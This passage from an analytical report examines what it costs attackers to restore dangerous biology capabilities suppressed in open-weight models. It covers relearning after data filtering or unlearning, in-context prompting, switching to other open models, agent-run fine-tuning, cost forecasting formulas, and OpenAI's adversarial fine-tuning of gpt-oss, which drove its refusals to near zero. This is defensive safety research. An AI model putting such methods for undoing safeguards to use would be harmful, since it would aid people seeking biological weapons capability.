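An attacker who wants a capability at level $p$ can retrain the published model, put the missing knowledge in its prompt, use a different open model or train a new one. The cost that matters is the lowest of these:

$$C_{\text{attack}}(p) = \min\{C_{\text{relearn}}(p),\; C_{\text{prompt}}(p),\; C_{\text{other}}(p),\; C_{\text{scratch}}(p)\}$$

Raising the cost of one route helps only until another becomes the cheapest. Suppose relearning costs $500 and the next cheapest route costs $2,000. If a safeguard makes relearning a hundred times as expensive, at $50,000, the attacker will switch routes and pay $2,000, only four times as much as before.

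Costs are comparable only at the same level of capability. A model that can find an answer in a passage may still be little help with a long project, so a cheap prompt doesn't always replace expensive retraining.

The cost of training from scratch is the upper limit on the cost of relearning, and it is quite low for some specialised models. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained needed about 5,700 exaFLOPs of pretraining, which would cost roughly $19,000 at the prices they used for relearning.

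### What a ready-made training set leaves out

Most published relearning costs assume that the attacker has a suitable training set. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their $50 estimate does, and that such a dataset may not always be available. Without one, the attacker has to find relevant documents and discard the wrong or useless ones, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues think data may become the main bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so the researchers suggest that a good training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. If the data cost $20,000, the $50 of compute would be about 0.25% of the total. A safeguard that made the compute ten times as expensive would raise the total by about 2%.

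The $200,000 is at best a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and for subjects other than biology. But WMDP covers fairly harmless material, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that fewer people could assemble a dangerous collection. They also say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a collection affects the results of training on it.

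Data for protein models is much cheaper. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and selecting sequences. They consider this reasonable because most of the relevant data is already public. For an attacker with the necessary skills, compute may therefore be most of the cost.

Filtering can produce a ready-made training set, because the developer ends up with a sorted collection of the material it removed. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish their collection. Maiwald and colleagues withheld the removed sequences, their models and their fine-tuning code.

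### Controlling access to pathogen data

If data is the bottleneck, governments could try to keep it scarce. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Unrestricted |
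| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of species they infect | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

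The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and the operator checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY. Existing systems haven't had to handle large AI training runs, which would need expensive, secure computing. The environment should also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so nobody could publish those models as open-weight.

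Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to both private and government-funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Restrictions would be lifted for pathogens causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

The idea has considerable support. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes growing support for managed access to high-risk data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework,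 says the concern is about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would reduce concerns about publishing model weights. Data controls could also make relearning harder in models that are already public, which new safeguards in the weights can't do. But the proposal covers only newly created data, so it would do little about the public sequences that make relearning easy in protein models. Other countries with major biology laboratories would also need to adopt similar rules, because data moves easily across borders.

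The framework assumes that a model needs data on a particular kind of virus to become good at working with it. The protein study gives some support for this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of their 650-million-parameter model, the loss of ability was largely limited to those families. The models didn't readily learn the missing ability from other viruses. The researchers call this encouraging for data controls.

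In another, less encouraging experiment, they took the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. On one benchmark, this closed 63% of the original gap between the filtered and unfiltered models in predicting the effects of viral mutations. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33%. Data that the filter allowed can therefore restore part of some abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if models generalise well from less sensitive data.

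### Pricing expertise

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model has to learn how or find someone who can. The simplest way to estimate this cost is to multiply the hours of work by an hourly wage. An engineer working 40 hours at $100 an hour would cost $4,000, about 50 times the highest estimate of the compute cost to restore the largest protein model. These figures for hours and wages are only illustrative because the relearning studies don't report how much staff time an attack took. A wage may understate the difficulty for a criminal, who can't advertise the job openly and could be reported by anyone they approach.

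Most of the staff cost doesn't depend on how long the attack runs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, compute and skill to run more. A safeguard that lasts ten times as many steps might therefore add almost nothing to the staff cost. The need for expertise mainly keeps out people who can't start an attack, and AI agents may soon help them start.

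### Agents that do the fine-tuning

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well AI agents can do this kind of engineering on harmless tasks. Each agent received a small base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent had to find or make its own training data and write its own code. The study used four base models and seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science.

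The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had reached only 9.9%. The best agent was still far behind professional teams, as the model developers' own fine-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, was much cheaper and scored only slightly lower than the best agent, at 18.1%.

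However, an attacker usually wants one capability and doesn't need a good general assistant. Agents did better on some narrow tasks. One agent trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%.

Agents did much worse on science knowledge, which is closer to what an attacker would need to restore after filtering. On graduate-level science questions, the best agent averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The official versions averaged only 36%, so the models' small size may be part of the problem. Still, success at teaching a model to call functions is weak evidence that an agent could rebuild a missing body of knowledge.

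When agents do succeed, they are much cheaper than staff. Rank and colleagues put the chip time at up to about $30 per task. One agent worked for more than nine hours, during which it wrote the code, recovered from a failed training run and fixed an error in the testing software. Its model usage fees came to $4.62.

Other projects try to give agents the experience they lack. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human know-how about planning, data preparation, training and testing into reusable instructions. Agents given these instructions consistently did better on PostTrainBench than agents with only a command line. Written expertise of this kind costs almost nothing to copy. *TREX* (2026) introduces a benchmark of ten fine-tuning tasks from research and industry, some of which require the agent to build the training set from scratch. If agents become good at building training sets, they will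 reduce the cost of data as well as engineering.

A company that hosts an agent can refuse to help with a harmful project or close the user's account, unless the agent runs on an open-weight model. In March, the best open-weight agents on PostTrainBench scored well below the leading closed ones, but by August the open-weight Kimi K3 had reached 36.6%, according to AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026), a leaderboard site. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can.

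In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark expects that within two years an agent will be able to take an objective, find a suitable open-weight model and improve it for that purpose without help. A relearning threshold for a model that people will use for years should therefore not depend on today's shortage of engineers. It may remain difficult for longer to tell whether the resulting model gives correct answers about a dangerous subject, because a real attacker may not have a test like the benchmarks above for the agent to aim for.

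### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can give it the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for one who had. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, but were also given the abstract in the open-book version.

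The filtered models did well on the open-book test, where they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no defence held up when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. A model that resists fine-tuning may therefore still provide the same help through easier methods.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model offers little extra help in this situation, because a person with a search tool could find and read the passage directly. That is convincing for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, but less so when the useful information is spread over hundreds of papers, or when someone needs help applying it to a problem that none of them covers. A capable model could save a lot of work in those cases even if it had never trained on the subject, and the open-book test doesn't measure this.

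Prompting also requires access to information, although a few passages may be enough where relearning would take a large collection. Controls on data can therefore make both prompting and relearning harder. Maiwald and colleagues suspect filtering may also be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction.

### Using another open model

Suppressing a capability loses most of its value once someone else publishes an equally capable model without the suppression. An attacker can then download that model and, at most, has to undo its refusal training, which takes little compute. Similarly, some agents in PostTrainBench downloaded a version of their base model that its developer had already fine-tuned, instead of training the base model themselves.

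How long suppression remains useful depends partly on how quickly other open models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026, using an index of general capability. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best from a US developer, was 177 days behind.

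How far open models lag varies with the subject and the test. Epoch AI reported in May that open models had since January been an average of four months behind on its general index. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

For cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and put the lag at six to seven months. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

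None of these estimates is specific to dangerous biology, where the lag could differ. They also compare open models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Suppose a developer released an open model as capable as the best closed one, with a dangerous capability suppressed. If open models continued to trail closed ones by the recent lag, and competing developers didn't suppress the same capability, another open model with that capability might appear within about three to seven months. Even a safeguard that would cost an attacker $1 million to undo would then provide very little protection.

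Most open releases have even less of a lead. If Amazon had suppressed a capability in Ergo that Kimi K3.1 Pro still had, an attacker could have used Kimi instead from the day Ergo came out. This is why developers' tests of marginal risk compare a new model with those already available. Suppression would last longer if the developers of competing open models did it too, because the attacker would then have to pay to relearn the capability in whichever model they chose.

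## How can relearning cost be forecast for a future model?

A developer deciding whether to filter the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model can't attack that model yet, so they have to forecast the relearning cost. The usual approach is to take a cost measured on a smaller model, scale it up for size, and reduce it for each year in which attackers' hardware and methods improve. The inputs to this calculation are poorly known. Starting from the protein-model measurements, plausible inputs give a cost of anywhere from $6 to $11,000 for restoring the capability in a 70-billion-parameter model three years from now.

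### The formula

The essay on open-weight safeguards and biological risk that estimated the 4.2-fold yearly fall in training costs also proposes a forecast. It assumes that relearning cost follows a power law in model size. If $C_0$ is the cost today for a model with $N_0$ parameters, the cost for a model with $N$ parameters after $t$ years is

$$C(N, t) = \frac{C_0 \, (N/N_0)^k}{r^t},$$

where $k$ is the scaling exponent and $r$ is the factor by which the cost falls each year. With $k = 1$, doubling the model's size doubles the cost. With $k = 1.5$, it multiplies the cost by 2.8.

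When the essay came out, nobody seemed to have published a measurement of the exponent $k$ for any safeguard, so it calculated how large $k$ would need to be. Suppose restoring a 7-billion-parameter model costs $200 today, and the developer wants to prevent an attacker with $10,000 from restoring a larger model for three years. At 700 billion parameters, $k$ must be at least 1.07 if only hardware improves, and 1.78 if training methods improve as well. At 70 billion parameters, both minimums double.

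The $200 figure is the essay's estimate of the cost of the attack on filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues. If the cost was $50, which is more likely, the exponents needed at 700 billion parameters rise to about 1.4 and 2.1. But the attack ended without showing full recovery, so $C_0$ may be higher than either figure, which would make the required exponents lower.

### Staying above a budget for three years

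For a safeguard to last $T$ years, relearning the suppressed capability must still cost more than the attacker's budget $B$ at the end of that period. If the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it must be at least $B \, r^T$ on the day of release. For a budget of $10,000 and three years, that is about $27,000 if costs fall 1.4-fold a year, the essay's estimate for hardware alone. It is about $740,000 if they fall 4.2-fold a year, the estimate for hardware and training methods together.

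The same relation gives the time a safeguard lasts:

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}.$$

If a safeguard costs $1 million to undo today, that cost would stay above $10,000 for almost 14 years at the slower rate but only 3.2 years at the faster one. Making the safeguard ten times as expensive to undo extends that time by 6.8 years at the slower rate and 1.6 at the faster one. A research group that needs two years to develop a tenfold improvement would therefore not keep up with the falling cost at the faster rate.

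### From 3 billion parameters to 70 billion

In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the largest filtered model, with 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79. The scaling exponents calculated from their results range from 0.7 to 1.9, depending on which model sizes are compared. The table extrapolates from this starting cost to a model with 70 billion parameters, 23 times as large.

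| Scaling exponent | Cost today | In three years, falling 1.4-fold a year | In three years, falling 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $430–720 | $160–260 | $6–10 |
| 1 | $1,100–1,800 | $400–670 | $15–25 |
| 1.5 | $5,300–8,900 | $1,900–3,200 | $72–120 |
| 1.9 | $19,000–31,000 | $6,800–11,400 | $250–420 |

The forecast relearning cost comes near $10,000 after three years only with the highest exponent and the slower rate of decline. With an exponent of 1.5, a model would need about 150 to 210 billion parameters for its relearning cost to stay above $10,000 at the slower rate, and 1.3 to 1.9 trillion at the faster one.

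This example illustrates the method but doesn't predict the cost of relearning for a language model. The missing protein data was public and in a standard format, whereas good text on virology may be hard to assemble. The two kinds of model could easily have different exponents as well as different starting costs.

A 70-billion-parameter language model would also normally be trained on trillions of tokens, far more than the protein models were. Longer pretraining might raise the relearning cost even if model size stayed the same, and the formula has no term for pretraining length.

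The table gives the cost of catching up with an unfiltered model of the same size. A forecast of the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability could have a much lower exponent, or even a negative one.

### How quickly does the cost fall?

The yearly factor $r$ is the product of two factors, one for cheaper computation and one for better methods. Researchers usually express the second as a compute efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this gain as the factor by which an innovation reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

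The essay's threefold gain is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists this alongside two other estimates of about three- to fourfold.

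More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and it counts improvements from post-training, which Epoch AI's older figure leaves out.

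Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large differences in the safeguard a developer needs:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Combined with hardware | Cost needed today to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | $27,000 |
| 1.8 (Epoch AI, slow end) | 2.5 | $160,000 |
| 3 (the essay) | 4.2 | $740,000 |
| 5.3 (Epoch AI, fast end) | 7.4 | $4.0 million |
| 6 (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 8.4 | $5.9 million |
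| 16 (MIRI, slow end) | 22.4 | $112 million |

Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models in that record for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

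Multiplying $r$ by seven would be a mistake, because loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it uses compute more efficiently. Only greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for a fixed result. Separating the two effects requires knowing how much compute was used for each model and the rate at which loss falls with compute.

The break in the trend may also exaggerate the change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and larger training runs then arrived together. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the next three years than the slope since February. Mowshowitz (2026) reports concerns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models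 divide text into tokens. He also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years evidently came after pretraining, where this measure can't detect it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replies with his own company's loss curve. He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ operations. The hardware-only rate therefore looks too low for anyone training a new model, though it is less clear that it is too low for someone retraining an old one.

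### Do cheaper pretraining methods make relearning cheaper?

Estimates of algorithmic progress apply to developers who can train a new model from scratch, with a new architecture and cleaner data. An attacker who downloads a model has to work with its existing architecture and whatever it learned in pretraining. The attacker can benefit from cheaper chips, better training algorithms and better-chosen text, but not from a more efficient architecture.

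*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how quickly pretraining has come to need less compute. Patel and Han paired the public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, trained small models on the pairings, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

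Their largest training budget was 10 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs needed to restore the 3-billion-parameter protein model. If all of these gains and hardware improvements applied to relearning, its cost would fall about 2.6-fold a year. A safeguard would then have to cost about $180,000 to undo today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years.

Even that may overstate what an attacker gains. Some of the 3.7-fold gain came from changes to the architecture. The 12-fold gain came largely from picking better pages out of huge collections of web text, which helps less when text on the subject is scarce. Patel and Han point out that larger models may also benefit less from carefully chosen data, because they have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

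There is also reason to expect that the sixfold estimate, which includes much larger models, does not apply to small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations do little or even do harm at small scale, and become valuable only as training compute grows. In its hypothetical example, a design saves 10% at $10^{20}$ operations and makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. The relearning runs measured so far used around $10^{19}$ operations.

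On the other hand, attackers may find savings that pretraining researchers never look for. Maiwald and colleagues tested only fine-tuning that updates every weight, and they think cheaper attacks, including editing the weights directly, are plausible. Such a discovery would cut the cost suddenly instead of by a steady percentage each year.

Relearning and training from scratch therefore need separate rates, $r_{\text{relearn}}$ and $r_{\text{scratch}}$. For an attacker choosing between these two routes, the forecast becomes

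$$C_{\text{attack}}(t) = \min\left\{\frac{C_{\text{relearn}}}{r_{\text{relearn}}^{\,t}},\; \frac{C_{\text{scratch}}}{r_{\text{scratch}}^{\,t}}\right\}.$$

Suppose the genome model Evo 2, which cost an estimated $10 million to train, had a safeguard that cost $1 million to undo. If the cost of relearning fell by a factor of 1.4 each year while the cost of training fell by a factor of 4.2, both would be about $490,000 after 2.1 years. After three years, relearning would cost $364,000 and training a new model $135,000. Slow progress in fine-tuning would therefore protect the model for only about two years. After that, an attacker would spend less by training a new model, and the attacker's costs would fall at the faster rate.

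### Predicting relearning without an attack

Forecasts also need data on many models, and attacking each one properly takes time. Two groups have looked for statistics that can be computed from the weights and a small amount of text and that predict relearning. Both statistics compare a model before and after unlearning.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier idea that unlearning is more durable when it moves the weights further. Because adding random noise also moves the weights a long way without removing any particular knowledge, the paper examines which weights moved and whether they mattered more for the forgotten subject than for everything else.

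To calculate their forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), they run the original model on 128 short passages about the subject to be forgotten and 128 about material to be kept. For the weight $W_{ij}$ on input $j$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average strength of that input on the two kinds of text. The weight's importance to each is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

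They then compare both patterns with $D$, the squared change that unlearning made to each weight:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine, and therefore FRAG, is high when unlearning has made its largest changes to the weights that matter most for the forgotten subject and left the others alone. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so training on unrelated text can barely move a weight whose input is strong only on the forgotten subject. This argument is weaker when the attacker has text on that subject, because such text activates those inputs again.

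For a 1-billion-parameter model, calculating FRAG took 25 seconds and the shortest attack took about 30 minutes. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the calculation took about four minutes and the shortest attack took over an hour.

The main test used 30 unlearned models. Each was a Llama model with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, to which one of five unlearning methods had been applied to remove one of three amounts of text from biographies of invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned each model for one pass over the forgotten and retained text. The rank correlation between FRAG and the amount recovered was −0.78, so models with a higher score usually recovered less. The correlation for the distance the weights had moved was −0.36. Without the six models made with Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, which they designed on the same principle as FRAG, the correlations were −0.74 and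 −0.10.

FRAG is good at separating methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly. It is much worse at ranking the second group, which includes RMU and most other common methods. Of the four such methods tested, RMU had the highest FRAG score at both model sizes, which should have made it the most durable, but the suppressed capabilities recovered the most under RMU on average.

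FRAG scores don't transfer between model sizes either. Selective pruning, an existing method, scored 0.39 in the smaller model and 0.94 in the larger one, yet the larger model recovered more than twice as much. So a developer couldn't calibrate FRAG on small models and then use it to forecast the relearning cost of a large one.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September 2026, calculates how sensitive a model's error on a set of texts is to a small change in each weight, by averaging the squared gradient. It then reports, as a percentage, how much unlearning changed this pattern of sensitivity. The texts cover the forgotten subject, closely related subjects and general topics.

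Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the change on the forgotten subject and the accuracy regained in the relearning test was 0.65. Models with a larger change tended to relearn more, so a large change was a warning sign, not evidence of durability. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Six of the models are also uninformative, because unlearning had barely changed three of them and had badly damaged the other three. The remaining five changed by similar amounts on the forgotten subject, between 6.1% and 7.6%, but regained from 6 to 30 percentage points. The statistic therefore can't explain much of the difference in how much they regained among the models a developer would seriously consider releasing.

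Results for one model may not apply to the next. RMU left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged. It changed the Llama models most on the forgotten subject, but it changed Zephyr 7B at least as much on related subjects it was supposed to preserve as on the forgotten one.

For now, these statistics are useful mainly for choosing which models to attack first. Neither gives a relearning cost in tokens or dollars, because both studies compared the statistics with how much capability a fixed attack recovered. Both statistics also require the original model for comparison. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version that knew the subject, so neither statistic works for data filtering, the safeguard with the highest measured relearning costs.

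### Testing a forecast

A forecast deserves trust if the same procedure has correctly predicted other relearning costs before they were measured. The developer first fixes the recovery criterion, the attack methods and the number of settings to try. They then train small models of several sizes with the recipe planned for the large one, attack each until it meets the criterion, and fit the exponent relating relearning cost to model size. Before attacking a larger model, they publish a predicted range for its relearning cost, so they can't adjust the attack or the criterion after seeing the result.

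The protein results show why this matters, even though nobody registered a prediction for them. Extrapolating from the compute needed for relearning at 150 million and 650 million parameters gives an exponent of 1.5 to 1.9 and a forecast of 42 to 82 exaFLOPs for the 3-billion-parameter model. That model actually needed 14 to 24. The forecast would have been 1.8 to 6 times too high, making a release look safer than it was, even though the model was less than five times as large as the 650-million-parameter one.

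A cruder forecast would have been more accurate. If the larger model is assumed to need as many tokens as the 650-million-parameter model, at 4.1 times the compute per token, the prediction is 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is inside the measured range. One success could be luck, but a fitted exponent should at least predict better than this assumption before anyone relies on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a similar test to trends in AI progress, fitting several kinds of curve and comparing how well each predicts data left out of the fit.

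The width of the predicted range matters as much as its centre. If a straight line relates $y = \ln C$ to $x = \ln N$, the standard 95% interval for a new model of size $x_*$ is

$$\hat{y} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements, $s$ is their scatter around the line, and $t$ is a multiplier that grows when there are few of them. The last term under the root grows as the forecast moves away from the sizes measured.

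Only three of the protein models give usable costs, because the two smallest had already recovered by the first checkpoint. A line fitted to the midpoints of those three costs has an exponent of 1.3 and predicts about $4,500 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Because there are only three measurements, $t$ is 12.7 and the 95% interval runs from less than a cent to about $11 billion. If the scatter stayed the same, training and attacking three models at each size would narrow the interval to roughly $700 to $28,000. That would be a useful forecast, but it wouldn't settle whether the cost exceeds $10,000. More runs also wouldn't help if the true relationship is curved.

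*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is a preregistered study of this kind, but of a different quantity, the compute a defender needs to train a model until it resists a particular attack on its safeguards. All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute needed grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). When the largest size was left out of the fit, the compute measured at that size fell within the fit's 95% interval. Leaving out each size in turn gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66.

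The study also found that the exponent increased with size, so a single power law would eventually underpredict. When the defender trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate. Relearning forecasts have the same weakness, because an exponent describes a particular safeguard, attack and criterion, and a developer who changes one of them has to measure it again.

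The size gap between the fitted models and the test model should match the gap in the real forecast. An accurate prediction for a model three times as large doesn't show that the fitted line will hold for one 23 times as large. The fit can still include attacks that stop before recovery, as lower bounds.

Testing the yearly fall in relearning cost takes longer, because researchers would have to attack the same published weights every year, using the best methods and cheapest hardware of the time but the same recovery criterion. These repeated attacks would measure $r$ for relearning directly. Until that data exists, forecasters have to take $r$ from studies of pretraining.

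### The largest sources of error

For the 70-billion-parameter forecast in three years' time, the inputs contribute very different amounts of uncertainty:

| Input | Range | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cost of the 3-billion-parameter model | $47–79 | 1.7-fold |
| Capability the attacker wants | predicting mutation effects, or filling in viral proteins | 2- to 5-fold |
| Yearly fall in cost | 1.4 to 4.2 | 27-fold |
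| Scaling exponent | 0.7 to 1.9 | 44-fold |

More frequent checkpoints would shrink only the smallest of these uncertainties. The exponent is the best target for research, because a developer can reduce its uncertainty now by training and attacking more models between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The yearly fall depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, so a forecast needs a range for it no matter how good the measurements become.

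Some errors affect every row of the table. If researchers missed a better attack, the estimated starting cost is too high, and so is every forecast based on it. Leaving out the cost of data lowers these estimates. Maiwald and colleagues also say that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to its ability to cause harm, so even an accurate forecast of the cost of reaching a given score wouldn't show how dangerous the restored model would be.

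## What do developers and governments require today before weights are released?

When deciding whether to release weights, developers ask how capable an attacker could make the model, and how much that would add to what people can already get elsewhere. The cost of relearning suppressed capabilities doesn't yet determine the decision. Laws in the European Union and California require large developers to assess and document risks, but they set no minimum for how hard a safeguard must be to undo.

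### An attacker with a million dollars

OpenAI came close to measuring relearning when it attacked gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the release: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat.

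In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a seven-figure US dollar compute budget, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Because the test fixed the attacker's budget and measured the resulting capability, it didn't estimate the cost of relearning. Even $1 million is more than 12,000 times the highest estimated cost of restoring the largest protein model in the study by Maiwald and colleagues.

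Despite its refusal training, the attacked model refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and it did as well on general tests as before the attack. On four biology tests, the attacked model beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the attacked model did about as well as o3 on average.

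OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, so o3 served as the baseline. If gpt-oss couldn't clearly exceed o3 even after a resource-intensive attack, it was probably below High too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, and the company published the weights.

The attack made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and none of the models completed any task in simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, so there was no suppressed skill to restore. The result reflects the limits of agents in 2025 more than the strength of any safeguard, and a newer model with better general skills could do much better after the same attack.

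### What the gpt-oss test left out

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. An attacker with $1 million could try to pretrain the model further on the removed documents. OpenAI didn't test this, though its paper lists it as a possible source of additional capability. The company therefore measured what an attacker could draw out of gpt-oss, but not how much it would cost to undo the filter.

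OpenAI made one indirect check by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but was trained without the same reduction in biology data. Their biology scores were about equal. The paper suggests that an attacker might gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the result could also mean that halving the data removed too little to matter, and it is weak evidence about the documents that the filter removed completely.

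The evaluation group METR reviewed the test before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. The main remaining disagreement was about the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but it didn't reveal or explain them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the attacked model's public scores came to a level that would have stopped the release.

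METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model left out better-resourced organisations. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own research and then publish the new weights. Anyone could then download the restored capability for free. The same is true whenever an attacker shares their work, so the cost of relearning for the first person may be a poor guide to what later users have to pay.

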